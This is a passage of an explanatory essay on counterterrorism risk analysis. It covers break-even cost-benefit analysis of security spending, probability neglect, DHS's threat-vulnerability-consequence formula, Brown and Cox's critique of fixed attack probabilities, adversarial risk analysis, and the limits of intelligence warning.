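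For the smaller attacks, the break-even point is a number of attacks per year, because even one certain attack a year would not justify the spending. In their 2011 article, Mueller and Stewart calculated 1,667 attacks a year, assuming $100 million in losses per attack and a 45% reduction in risk. They found these numbers implausible. In the twelve years after September 2001, they counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or committed violence in the United States, killing 19 people in total.

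Their own assumptions allow a rough check. The Fort Hood and Boston attacks together cost about $600 million, or $50 million a year over the twelve years. If security and vigilance removed 95% of the risk, losses without them would have been about twenty times as high, or $1 billion a year. The new spending would have prevented half of those losses, or $500 million a year, and cost 150 times that amount. The case against the spending is therefore very strong for attacks of the kind that actually happened, but twelve years of records provide little evidence about an attack that might come once in a century.

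The table also considers only one kind of attack at a time, although a single budget guards against all of them. Ten London-sized attacks a year, one September 11 every four years and a 1% yearly chance of a nuclear explosion at Grand Central would each provide a third of the benefit needed to justify the spending, so all three together would be just enough. Ten London-sized attacks a year is still far more than the record suggests. The nuclear case is harder to dismiss, since a 3% yearly chance would be enough without any other attacks. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who believes the chance is that high should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, and most of the $75 billion was spent on other things.

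Mueller and Stewart also answer people who think the record conceals successes. Officials often claim to have stopped plots that they cannot disclose, but when the *Washington Post* reporter Dana Priest asked for examples, even in general terms, she received none. Others believe that security deters attackers who never appear in any count. Mueller and Stewart ask why there were so few plots in the months after September 2001, before the new measures were working. The scarcity of plots in that period is decent evidence against a large pool of determined amateurs, but weaker evidence against a small, capable group, which might need years to prepare.

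Valuing lives more highly would not justify the total spending. A study for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed counting a death from terrorism at twice the usual $6 million to $7 million. But deaths account for only about $20 billion of the $200 billion in mostly economic losses that Mueller and Stewart attribute to September 11, so doubling the value of each death would raise the total loss by a tenth. Even a tenfold catastrophe premium on those deaths would lower the break-even rate only to about two such attacks every five years.

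The calculation is more useful for single measures than for a whole budget. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If that removed 90% of the risk, it would pay for itself if there would otherwise be one attack like September 11 every 60 years, or six or seven like Boston every year. Some people would find the 60-year figure plausible. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much, but Mueller and Stewart judged that they reduced the risk by a negligible amount over the alternatives. Hardened cockpit doors seemed to them well worth the money.

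### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Sunstein offered a psychological explanation for excessive precaution. When a danger arouses strong emotions, he argued, people think about how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. He cited experiments and the public's reactions to anthrax, abandoned waste dumps and the pesticide Alar.

*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes one of the experiments, which the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. Some participants imagined a study with some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and others imagined one with some chance of losing $20. Everyone said how much they would pay to avoid the bad outcome. The median payment to avoid losing the money was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the median was $7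 at 1% and $10 at 99%.

So people would pay little more to avoid a shock when it was 99 times as likely. Emotion may not be the only reason. People can easily multiply a $20 loss by its probability, but few know how much avoiding a shock is worth to them.

Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011) reports a second experiment, in which Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser asked law students at Harvard and Chicago what they would pay to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. Students who read a plain question offered about $60 on average, and those who first read a gruesome description of cancer offered $210. Both groups faced the same risk, so this comparison shows only that emotion raises what people will pay to avoid a risk. After a vivid description, people would also pay the same amount even when the risk differed tenfold, which is the evidence that they neglected probability.

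The dollar amounts themselves mean little, because the smallest payment above zero on the students' form was $25. If a life is valued at $6 million to $7 million, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth about $6.50.

Neglecting the probability of a threat can also make people less safe. When a sniper was shooting people around Washington in October 2002, residents took precautions out of proportion to the risk. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, thought it highly likely that some of these, such as extra driving, put them in more danger.

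Officials can build the same mistake into a formula. According to the 2011 article by Mueller and Stewart, DHS often gave possible targets up to 80 points for vulnerability and the consequences of an attack and up to 20 for its likelihood, then added the two scores. A target with scores of 80 and 0 would rank above one with 50 and 20, even though the first had no chance of being attacked, whereas multiplying the scores would rank it last.

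Stern and Wiener point out that people tend to ignore a rare catastrophe altogether before the first attack of its kind, and overrate the chance of another only afterwards. A government that corrected only for panic would miss the earlier period of neglect, when precautions might do the most good.

### When the numbers are guesses

Critics of cost-benefit analysis object that an invented probability makes a guess look like a measurement. Benjamin Friedman, a defence researcher, replied in *The Terrible 'Ifs'* (2008) that the method does not require eliminating uncertainty, because its purpose is to bring all the costs into the debate and make people admit that they are choosing between dangers. Break-even analysis answers the objection more fully, since it requires only a judgement about whether the probability exceeds a certain figure.

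That reply is correct but incomplete, because the formula still contains *r* and *L*, which analysts may also have to guess. Mueller and Stewart did not base their 50% on a measurement. If the $1 billion measure removes 5% of the risk instead of half, its break-even probability is 20% instead of 2%. An agency that wants its programme approved can use an optimistic estimate of how well it works. Break-even analysis is convincing when the conclusion stays the same across every believable value of *r* and *L*, as it does for Boston-sized attacks. Even if the new spending had removed all of the risk, it would have broken even only if there would otherwise have been 150 such attacks a year.

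Very large losses cause a different problem, which the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman described in 2009 in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. When people have little data about extreme outcomes, they should assign probabilities with fat tails, which fall only slowly as the outcomes get worse. Weitzman proved that under certain assumptions the expected loss is then infinite, so a society should give up almost anything to reduce the risk slightly. He accepted that in practice the loss must have some limit. But the recommendation then depends on where the analyst sets that limit, and the analyst cannot determine it from data.

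The same thing can happen with attacks. Suppose an attack that kills ten people happens once a year, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack five times rarer. Attacks that kill 100 then add 20 expected deaths a year, attacks that kill 1,000 add 40, and the figure keeps doubling with each tenfold increase. An analyst who stops at attacks that kill 10 million gets a total of 1,270 expected deaths a year, and one who goes on to a billion gets 5,110. In both cases, just over half of the total comes from the largest attack counted, which has never happened. If attacks instead became rarer faster than they became deadlier, for example twenty times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, the total would stay below 20 however large the attacks the analyst included.

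The economist William Nordhaus answered Weitzman in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), arguing that the infinite result needs very special assumptions about both the probabilities and people's aversion to risk. The number of people alive also limits the deaths any attack could cause. These replies make the result finite, but it depends mostly on the least known part of the calculation.

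Break-even analysis is also least helpful for the disasters that most worry advocates of precaution. For a $100 trillion catastrophe, the $1 billion measure that halves the risk breaks even at one chance in 50,000 a year. Officials may be able to say whether the chance of an attack is above 2%, but they can hardly say whether it is above one in 50,000. The method can still compare two measures against the same disaster, because the probability and the loss are the same for both. If securing weapons material removes twice as much of the risk per dollar as scanning cargo, it is the better purchase whatever the chance of an attack.

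Liberty has no market price, and Stern and Wiener would describe effects on it in words when they can't be quantified. Break-even analysis can also show how large a loss of liberty would cancel out a measure's net benefit. Suppose an official thinks the annual chance of the $100 billion attack is 6%. The measure that halves the risk then has an expected benefit of $3 billion a year and costs $1 billion, leaving a net benefit of $2 billion, or about $6 for each American. If the measure also lets the government read everyone's messages, the public can ask whether $6 a person each year is worth that loss of privacy.

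This kind of average works badly when a few people bear the burden. An innocent person detained without trial loses years of his life, while most people lose nothing. Friedman, following Sunstein, recommends that decision makers consider how fairly costs and benefits are distributed as well as their totals. That is good advice, but it means the decision no longer rests on the formula alone.

The harm from fear is also hard to count because damage estimates already include some of it. Mueller and Stewart estimate that the Boston bombing did about five times as much damage as the Fort Hood shooting, though it killed fewer people, partly because people cancelled trips and businesses closed. Adding a separate charge for public anxiety could count the same harm twice, but leaving it out ignores real distress, which people suffer even when the danger is small. Mueller and Stewart think officials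 should be roughly neutral about risk and should not spend money to satisfy fears when it could save more lives elsewhere.

### A reviewer for security measures

Stern and Wiener doubted that agencies would do this work unless required to. Since 1981, American federal agencies have had to send each major regulation, with a cost-benefit analysis, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that can return a rule if the analysis is poor. Presidents of both parties have kept this system. In 2006, Stern and Wiener found no public sign of an equivalent for wars, detention or other counterterrorism measures.

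The proposed review body would have expert staff from outside the agencies under review and authority from the president to check unwarranted policies. It might sit in the National Security Council, in OIRA or in a joint group, and the UN Security Council could have its own analysts. The reviewers would examine measures before and after the government adopted them. They could keep some reviews secret, and nobody could challenge their findings in court.

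As far as the public record shows, nobody has created such a body. OIRA reviews homeland security regulations, but its governing order exempts rules about military and foreign affairs functions, and a decision to invade a country or watch a suspect is not a regulation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, examines counterterrorism programmes for one kind of side effect, harm to privacy and civil liberties, but it can only advise.

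Outside requests for analysis have also had little effect. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked DHS to study the costs and benefits of scanning every US-bound shipping container, DHS agreed that the study would be useful but said it "would place significant burdens on agency resources". Mueller and Stewart thought a few skilled analysts could have done it within a year.

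Advocates of quick action will object that reviews cause delay. Stern and Wiener answer that reviewers can study likely situations in advance and shorten their work in an emergency, and that the Bush administration spent months preparing for the Iraq war anyway. Their answer is convincing for decisions about wars and scanners, but less so for responding to a tip about an attack the next day.

A review is less certain to have prevented the mistake in Iraq, because the reviewers would have had the same faulty intelligence as everyone else. The economists Davis, Murphy and Topel weighed the costs and benefits in an unpublished paper dated March 2003. Their analysis favoured the war, partly because they left out the chance that an invasion would increase terrorism. A review body could at least have insisted on including that risk, since many experts had predicted the increase.

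Stern and Wiener argue that such an analysis should not bind the government. If officials always followed it, an enemy who learned which attacks they had judged too unlikely to guard against could choose one of those, making it more likely than the analysts had forecast. Good analysts would have to account for the enemy's response to their conclusions.

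## The case for modelling the attacker's choices

If attackers choose their targets for reasons, a defender who understands those reasons can predict some of the choices. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible will probably avoid a stadium once guards have secured it, but a group that wants to destroy a particular embassy may come back with a larger bomb. Some statisticians and operations researchers have therefore proposed deriving the probability of each attack from what the attacker wants, knows and can do, instead of asking experts to estimate it directly. They presented much of their case in a dispute over how the Department of Homeland Security ranked threats.

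### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The disputed formula is

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. If there is a 2% chance of an attempt each year, half of attempts would succeed, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, the risk is 100 deaths a year. This is the ordinary expected loss, with the probability split in two so that intelligence analysts can estimate the threat and engineers the vulnerability.

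An official who uses the formula to choose a defence can go wrong, because attackers respond to defences. Stronger doors that halve the vulnerability will halve the risk, to 50 deaths a year, only if the threat stays at 2%.

DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, a much larger calculation of the same kind, in January 2006. The method, probabilistic risk assessment, comes from the study of accidents at nuclear reactors. Analysts draw a tree of the events that could lead to a disaster, estimate a probability for each branch, and multiply the probabilities along each path. DHS's tree covered 28 biological agents and ran from a group's decision to attack, through its choice of weapon and target, to the casualties. Experts estimated the probabilities of the group's choices much as they would estimate the probability that a valve fails.

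DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, to review the assessment. In 2008 the review committee recommended that nobody base decisions on it until DHS had corrected its faults. Some were plain mistakes, such as how DHS calculated the expected number of repeated attacks. DHS had also reported only relative risks, which showed officials that one agent ranked above another but not whether either was dangerous enough to justify a billion-dollar programme. Above all, the committee objected to the experts' probabilities. Terrorists watch the defences and adjust to them, so the probability that they choose a given attack should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

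In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five members of the committee illustrated this with the attacks of 2001. They argued that experts using DHS's method would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to it choosing aircraft as the weapon. Multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant.

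The analogy needs some care, because an analyst can be right to give one exact plot a small probability when many others are possible. The error is to spread the probability over plots as if the attacker had no preference between them. Suppose a group could carry out any one of ten plots, nine of which would kill 100 people and the tenth 3,000. An analyst who thinks all ten equally likely expects 390 deaths. But if the group wants to kill as many people as possible, it will choose the tenth and kill 3,000.

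The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", which left it free to decide which recommendations qualified. Two years later, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the method in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They called expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. They also saw no fundamental difference between judging the probability of an attack and that of an earthquake, since every probability depends on what the person judging it knows. This argument has some merit, since a bookmaker can quote odds on an election without a theory of why people vote as they do. But voters seldom consult the odds before deciding how to vote, whereas an attacker has good reason to find out what the defender expects.

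### Rankings that defeat or fulfil themselves

The fullest reply came from Gerald Brown, an operations researcher who had sat on the review committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine that experts rank five attacks from most to least likely and that the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail, so he carries out the third. His use of the ranking makes it wrong, because the two attacks rated most likely now have no chance of happening.

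Another attacker, who has no idea what would work, might take the experts' list as advice and carry out whichever attack it ranks as most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be accurate only because the attacker followed it, and a list in random order would have been just as accurate. The experts might have written the same list in both cases, so its accuracy depends on what the attacker does with it and not on the experts' skill.

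DHS could keep its rankings secret, although an attacker can guess much of them from where the guards stand. Even secret rankings would have a problem, because vulnerability depends partly on the attacker's patience, as Brown and Cox point out. Suppose the chance of getting a weapon through a gate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100% on any given day. An inspector who tests the gate on random days will report a vulnerability of 50%. An attacker who watches the gate and waits for a day when his chance is at least 90% will succeed 95% of the time, after an average wait of ten days.

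### An attacker who does research first

In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, A or B, perhaps on different port cities. Both sides believe that A has a 0.3 probability of success and B a 0.6 probability. A successful attack kills 1 million people in an unguarded city, 200,000 in a lightly guarded one and 100,000 in a heavily guarded one. The defender can guard one city heavily or both lightly. Since the attacker wants only to succeed, a conventional analyst predicts B and recommends guarding only B's target.

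Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and then he carries it out. There is a 40% chance that it won't, and then he falls back on A, which succeeds three times in ten. Compared with no defence, the expected savings are:

- Guarding B alone: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives
- Guarding both lightly: (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000 lives

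Splitting the budget saves 36,000 more lives. The analyst's figures for A and B were correct, and the attacker never saw them. But the analyst wrongly assumed that the attacker would know no more on the day of the attack than the analyst knew when planning the defence.

The attacker's research does not always matter to the defender. If the attacker could learn only that B's chance was either 0.4 or 0.8, and that A's was either 0.25 or 0.35, he would choose B whatever he found, and the defender would be right to guard B alone. So the defender needs to know whether the attacker can learn anything that would change his choice, and can ignore information that would only make his estimates more precise.

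### The worst case over a set of probabilities

The defender may have no idea what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox consider three possibilities, each giving different probabilities of attack on A and B. If the attacker can test only B, he chooses A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. If he can learn nothing useful, he certainly chooses B. If he can test both and prefers A when both would work, he chooses A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. The other 28% of the time, he finds that neither would work and does not attack.

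All three pairs fit what the defender knows, and together they form what Brown and Cox call an uncertainty set. They recommend choosing the defence whose greatest expected loss, over the whole set, is smallest. Working out the expected deaths for each defence gives:

| What the attacker can find out | Guard A alone | Guard B alone | Guard both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
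| Nothing useful | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether each will work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| Worst of the three | 612,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

For example, if only B is guarded and the attacker can test both A and B, there is a 30% chance of a million deaths at A and a 42% chance of 100,000 at B, or 342,000 expected deaths. Splitting the budget has by far the smallest worst case.

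This rule is milder than maximin because it compares expected losses rather than worst outcomes. It resembles the pessimism about probabilities that Buchak describes.

The rule can still be too cautious. If the attacker can learn nothing, splitting the budget leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding B alone. If the only other possibility is that he can test B, guarding B alone has the lower expected loss whenever the defender is more than 37.5% sure that the attacker can learn nothing. Yet a defender following the rule would split the budget even when 90% sure. A defender with some evidence about the attacker's methods would do better to use it.

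### What the analyst does not know to ask

Ezell had a similar answer. Intelligence analysts, he wrote, already consider what terrorists know when they judge the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. They relied on an invented record of about 2,100 past attacks, some by elite members of a group and some by ordinary ones:

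| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is the better choice for both kinds of attacker. It looks worse in the bottom row only because the ordinary members, who usually fail whichever they choose, made nearly all the attempts at B. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. A defender who has only the bottom row will conclude that A is four times as likely to succeed as B and will spend the budget on stopping A. If those defences drove everyone to B, the defender would expect the share of attacks that succeed to fall from 29% to 11%, but at the rates in the table it would rise to 49%.

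The example doesn't explain why the elite attackers tried B only 11 times when it nearly always worked for them. If they seldom had the opportunity, guarding A would drive few of them to B and would do less harm than the calculation suggests. Even so, total successes and failures cannot show how attackers will fare after they change their plans.

Each side is right about a different kind of ignorance. Ezell's defence requires analysts to average over the possibilities, which they can do when they don't know whether the attacker has tested B, by giving that a probability. They can't do this for a distinction they have never thought of, such as the one between elite and ordinary attackers.

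A good fit to past events also gives little reassurance. Ezell cited the standards of 80% accuracy and 70% precision set for a crisis-warning system at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Brown and Cox answered with an evaluation of the system, which found that a naive model could come close to both figures by relying on whether a conflict was already under way. Such a model misses the start and end of every conflict, which are the events a government most wants to know about.

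### Dividing a budget against chance and against an enemy

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found in *Nature plays with dice* that a defender dividing a limited budget between sites should concentrate the money where it does the most good if the threat is random. If an enemy picks the target, the defender should instead spread the money to lower the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

Suppose site X would lose 100 if hit and site Y would lose 60. The defender has six units of protection, each of which cuts the loss at one site by 10. If a storm will hit one of the sites, with a 70% chance of hitting Y, each unit saves an expected 7 at Y and 3 at X, so all six should go to Y. The expected loss is then 30, all from the chance that the storm hits X.

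An attacker who wants to do the most damage would hit X and destroy 100. The defender should put five units at X and one at Y against him, so that he can destroy only 50 at either site. Any other division would let him destroy more than 50 at one of them. Dividing money in proportion to what each site could lose is common, but it is not best in either case. If units were divisible, it would put 3.75 at X and 2.25 at Y, and the attacker would destroy 62.5 at X.

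The advice to concentrate protection against chance hazards depends on the assumption in Golany and colleagues' model that every unit of protection does as much good as the first. Most protection has diminishing returns, so even a defender against storms should spread it to some extent.

### When to show the defences

Levelling the losses also assumes that the attacker values the targets as the defender does. Game theory drops this assumption. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest game, in which the defender moves first and the attacker sees her defence before choosing a target. She solves the game backwards. For each defence *d*, she works out *a*(*d*), the attack that would give him the highest expected utility, meaning the average value to him of the possible outcomes. She then picks the *d* that is best for her, given that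 *a*(*d*) will follow.

Suppose Y is a national monument and the attacker counts every loss there double.

| Units at X and Y | Loss at X and Y | Value to the attacker of X and Y | He attacks | Defender loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 70 and 30 | 70 and 60 | X | 70 |
| 4 and 2 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 80 | Y | 40 |
| 5 and 1 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 100 | Y | 50 |
| 6 and 0 | 40 and 60 | 40 and 120 | Y | 60 |

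The defender now does best with four units at X and two at Y. She lets X remain the more damaging target because she knows that the attacker prefers Y, and she loses 40 instead of 50. If she has misjudged him and he counts both sites equally, he will hit X and she will lose 60. With the five-and-one division she never loses more than 50, whatever he prefers, so she should choose four and two only if she is more than 50% sure of her judgement.

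She might do better by hiding her defences. If the attacker ignored them, he would choose Y, because without protection Y is worth 120 to him and X is worth 100. She could then secretly put all six units at Y and lose nothing. But if he guessed what she had done, he would attack X and she would lose 100.

Showing the defences is better when they are strong enough to deter the attacker. Suppose he values his losses from an attack at 90, perhaps because they would include his best people. If he can see four units at X and two at Y, neither target is worth that loss and he doesn't attack. If he can't see them, he expects to gain 120 at Y, so he attacks and the defender loses 40.

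A defender who cannot protect every target should hide which ones are protected. Suppose she has one patrol and two sites worth 100 each. An attacker who can see the patrol will always hit the other site. If she instead tosses a coin each morning to decide where the patrol goes, the attacker will run into it half the time, and the expected loss falls to 50. She can publish the fact that she tosses a coin, which might deter him, as long as she conceals the result. Air marshals work on a similar principle, since attackers may know that marshals exist but not which flights they are on.

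Brown and Cox also favour letting attackers learn credible facts about the defences, but one of their reasons is mistaken. They write that the defender in the port example faces the lowest risk when the attacker can test both attacks, because only then might he not attack at all. Testing does make an attempt less likely, but it raises the expected number of deaths. An attacker who can test both attacks succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 60% for one who can learn nothing. With both cities lightly guarded, the expected deaths are 144,000 if he can test both and 120,000 if he can learn nothing. Disclosing facts about the defences will help to deter him if they make every target look worse, but will save him a failed attempt if they help him tell a good plan from a bad one.

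A display of strength can also reveal what the defender values most, and the same attackers may be watching for many years. *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) describes a model of hostage-taking in which terrorists use a government's past concessions to estimate what it will concede next. In such a model, a ransom that saves lives this year also raises the expected reward for taking hostages next year.

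### Adversarial risk analysis

To solve a game like this exactly, the defender has to know what the attacker wants and how he rates his chances. When neither side can see the other's move, the standard solution also requires each to know what the other knows. Banks and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since terrorists conceal their aims. They also object that game theorists tend to recommend expensive defences because they assume the opponent will do as much damage as possible. Finally, they object that many games have several solutions, with no clear way to choose between them.

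Adversarial risk analysis still models the attacker's decision but treats his aims and beliefs as uncertain. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (El-Amine, 2021) sets out roughly the following steps for the case where the attacker sees the defences.

1. The analyst lists the possible defences, attacks and outcomes, and describes a range of attackers. Each has a utility function *U*, which measures how much he values an outcome, and a set of beliefs *P* about how likely each outcome is. The analyst gives more weight to the attackers who seem more plausible.
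2. A computer draws one attacker at random from this range.
3. For a given defence *d*, it calculates how good each attack *a* looks to him, adding up over the possible outcomes *s*:

   value to attacker of *a* = sum of *P*(*s* | *d*, *a*) × *U*(*d*, *a*, *s*)

4. It records the attack with the highest value.
5. It repeats the last three steps thousands of times. The share of draws in which *a* comes out best is the estimate of *p*(*a* | *d*), the probability of attack *a* if the defender chooses *d*.
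6. The analyst uses these probabilities to score the defence, where *V*(*d*, *a*) is the defender's own expected utility if attack *a* follows:

   value to defender of *d* = sum of *p*(*a* | *d*) × *V*(*d*, *a*)

7. After doing the same for every other defence, the defender chooses the one with the highest value.

In the formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence, an expert supplied the threat as a number. Here the threat is *p*(*a* | *d*), which changes whenever the defence changes. The analysis produces this value, as the National Research Council had asked.

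In the two-site example, suppose the defender believes that the attacker multiplies losses at Y by some number between one and three, with every value equally likely. If she puts four units at X and two at Y, he will prefer Y when that number is above 1.5. About 750 of every 1,000 simulated attackers will therefore attack Y, and the other 250 will attack X. The expected loss is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 60, or 45. This is lower than the certain loss of 50 from the five-and-one division, so she should still use her guess about the monument even though she is unsure how strongly he feels about it.

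Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty. The outcome would depend partly on luck even if the defender knew both sides' choices. She also doesn't know the attacker's aims, resources and beliefs, which the simulation covers by sampling many possible attackers. And she doesn't know how he makes decisions. He might calculate carefully, follow a habit or choose at random.

The method is harder to apply when the attacker can't see the defences, because he must then guess what they are and the defender must predict what he will guess. An analyst can continue this reasoning for as many rounds as the evidence supports and then treat the remaining possibilities as equally likely. According to experiments that Banks and colleagues cite, people rarely reason beyond the second round except in highly structured games such as chess.

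The amount of computation also grows very quickly with the number of targets. El-Amine considers a defender and an attacker who each divide a budget between targets in steps of a tenth. With two targets, each has 11 possible plans and the whole analysis takes just over a million calculations. With five targets, each has 1,001 plans and the analysis takes about 10 quadrillion. El-Amine found a way to approximate the answer by simulation, so the size of the problem makes the analysis harder but not impossible.

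### What the defender still has to guess

Good estimates of the attacker's aims are harder to get than computing power. Researchers have applied adversarial risk analysis to piracy and convoy routes, and *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* (Gil and Parra-Arnau, 2019) applies it to monitoring suspicious profiles online. But the most extensive application El-Amine could find was for a railway operator worried about pickpockets and fare evaders. The operator sees those offences every day and can check its assumptions against them, which nobody can do for an attack that has never happened.

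Modelling the attacker's choices still requires guesses, but they are about the attacker's aims and beliefs rather than the probability of an attack. This is an improvement where there is evidence about those aims and beliefs. Analysts can use captured documents, interrogations and a group's own statements to learn whether it wants deaths, publicity or territory, but these sources are much less useful for judging whether the chance of an attack next year is 1% or 3%. Analysts can also change one assumption at a time and see whether the recommended defence changes.

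A wrong assumption about attackers' aims can seriously mislead the analysis, however. If the aviation analysts of 1999 had built their assumption that hijackers want to negotiate into an adversarial risk analysis, none of the thousands of simulated hijackers would have chosen to die. As a partial remedy, the National Research Council suggested having a "red team" play the terrorists and try to beat the defences. The team may think of aims and methods that the analysts left out.

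It is also easier to estimate where a group will attack than whether it will attack at all. In the two-site example, every simulated attacker chose one of the sites. To estimate the yearly chance of any attack, which break-even analysis requires, the analyst has to include not attacking as an option and judge what the attacker would lose in people, money and support by attacking. The simulation can turn those judgements into a probability that is only as reliable as they are.

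### Attackers who do not optimise

All these methods seem to require an attacker who calculates, and many terrorists don't appear to. The essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* argues that terrorist groups' records show them to be generally ineffective, to contradict their own aims and to sabotage themselves. It concludes that people take part mainly for company and status. If that is right, a group may choose a target because a rival group attacked something similar, or because one of its members lives nearby, and an elaborate model of its strategy will predict the wrong target.

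Banks and colleagues reply that adversarial risk analysis does not require a perfectly rational opponent. A defender might give a one-third chance to each of three kinds of attacker: one who looks for the game-theoretic solution, one who thinks only one step ahead and one who doesn't think strategically at all. She can simulate all three. In the two-site example, suppose that a third of the simulated attackers toss a coin to choose a target and the rest behave as before. The expected loss with four units at X and two at Y rises from 45 to about 47, which is still below 50, so her decision stays the same.

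An analyst can also give the attacker a utility function that rewards status, but this works only if there is some independent reason, such as interviews with former members, to think the group wants status. A utility function that can include anything can be made to fit whatever a group has already done, so the fit is no evidence that it predicts what the group will do next.

Another reason not to rely too heavily on the record of incompetent groups is that most of them never came close to causing a catastrophe. The few groups that could cause one would need money, skill and years of discipline. They are likely to plan more carefully than the average group, although there have been too few of them to be sure.

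The objection weakens detailed forecasts more than it weakens the case against fixed probabilities. An attacker can walk past a guarded door and try the next one without doing any mathematics, and that is enough to make a fixed estimate of the threat wrong. Levelling the losses also works whether or not the attacker reasons well. With five units at X and one at Y, an attacker who can reach only those two places destroys 50 whichever he chooses.

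## The case for preparing for surprise rather than predicting it

Putting five units at X and one at Y protects the defender against misjudging which of the two sites the attacker prefers, but it does not protect a third site that nobody listed. Probability estimates and attacker models cover only the attacks that somebody has thought of. Some planners therefore conclude that governments should put less effort into predicting attacks and more into coping with whichever one comes.

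### Why better intelligence will not be enough

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that no reorganisation of intelligence agencies will prevent strategic failures. The evidence before an attack is ambiguous, so analysts hedge, and the reforms that follow a failure do not last. Leaders usually make the worst mistakes, often by dismissing a correct estimate because it conflicts with what they already believe.

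After Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in 1973, Israeli reformers proposed six changes, including a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central evaluation unit. Betts lists an American counterpart to each, but American agencies had also failed to foresee the war.

Many remedies reduce one kind of error by increasing another. In 1973, officials disregarded signs of war because finished assessments had made war look unlikely. One remedy is to pay more attention to raw reports, but in the Cyprus crisis of 1974, leaders' preference for the latest raw reports over considered analysis contributed to another failure, according to a Senate committee that Betts cites. A Federation of American Scientists post on a later book by Betts gives a similar example. After September 2001, the main recommendation was that agencies share more information, but a decade earlier,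 after the Aldrich Ames espionage case, overseers had urged them to restrict it.

Betts finds the same problem in proposals to change how analysts argue. If they assume the worst about every report, the government pays for defences it doesn't need and leaders become less sensitive to real threats. An agency can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, but colleagues can ignore objections that they know he has to make. American agencies tried this after the 1973 war, according to *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, a CIA paper prompted by Israel's apparent failure to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023. Leaders can also listen to competing analyses, but then they can choose the one that suits their policy.

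Israel had a false alarm before the 1973 war, much as America had before Pearl Harbor. Its commanders thought an attack more likely in May than they did in October, when it came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that after wrongly expecting an attack in May, he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. A correct warning can also look like a mistake, because the enemy may call off the attack once he has lost the advantage of surprise.

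A good forecasting record does not prove much. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war and said that he was "only wrong twice". If he made one forecast a year, he was right about 96% of the time, yet he missed both world wars.

According to RAND's *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004), large inquiries have followed missed attacks since Pearl Harbor, but exaggerated warnings rarely received comparable scrutiny before the Iraq war. An inquiry that looks for missed signals will tend to find some, as the 9/11 Commission did. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (2024) describes a paradox drawn from Betts's work, in which accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable.

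Betts showed that some intelligence failures will happen, but not that warning is worthless, and he allowed that modest reforms could make errors less frequent. *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (Trujillo, 2012) reports Betts's conclusion that all we have left is a "tolerance for disaster". A planner can use this conclusion, resigned as it sounds, by assuming that the warning may not come and working out how to limit the damage.

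### Warning as one method among several

Paul Bracken, a professor at Yale who co-edited *Managing Strategic Surprise*, complains that scholars have spent decades rediscovering that warning is hard. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence and Risk Management*, he lists six ways to manage risk, though he allows that someone else might count five or seven:

- Protect the most important assets so that they survive without warning.
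- Break a large problem into smaller ones and deal with them in turn.
- Give warning, so that people can prepare for a particular event.
- Stay agile, so that people and equipment can switch quickly to whatever happens.
- Share the burden with allies.
- Make the surroundings less dangerous, for example through diplomacy.

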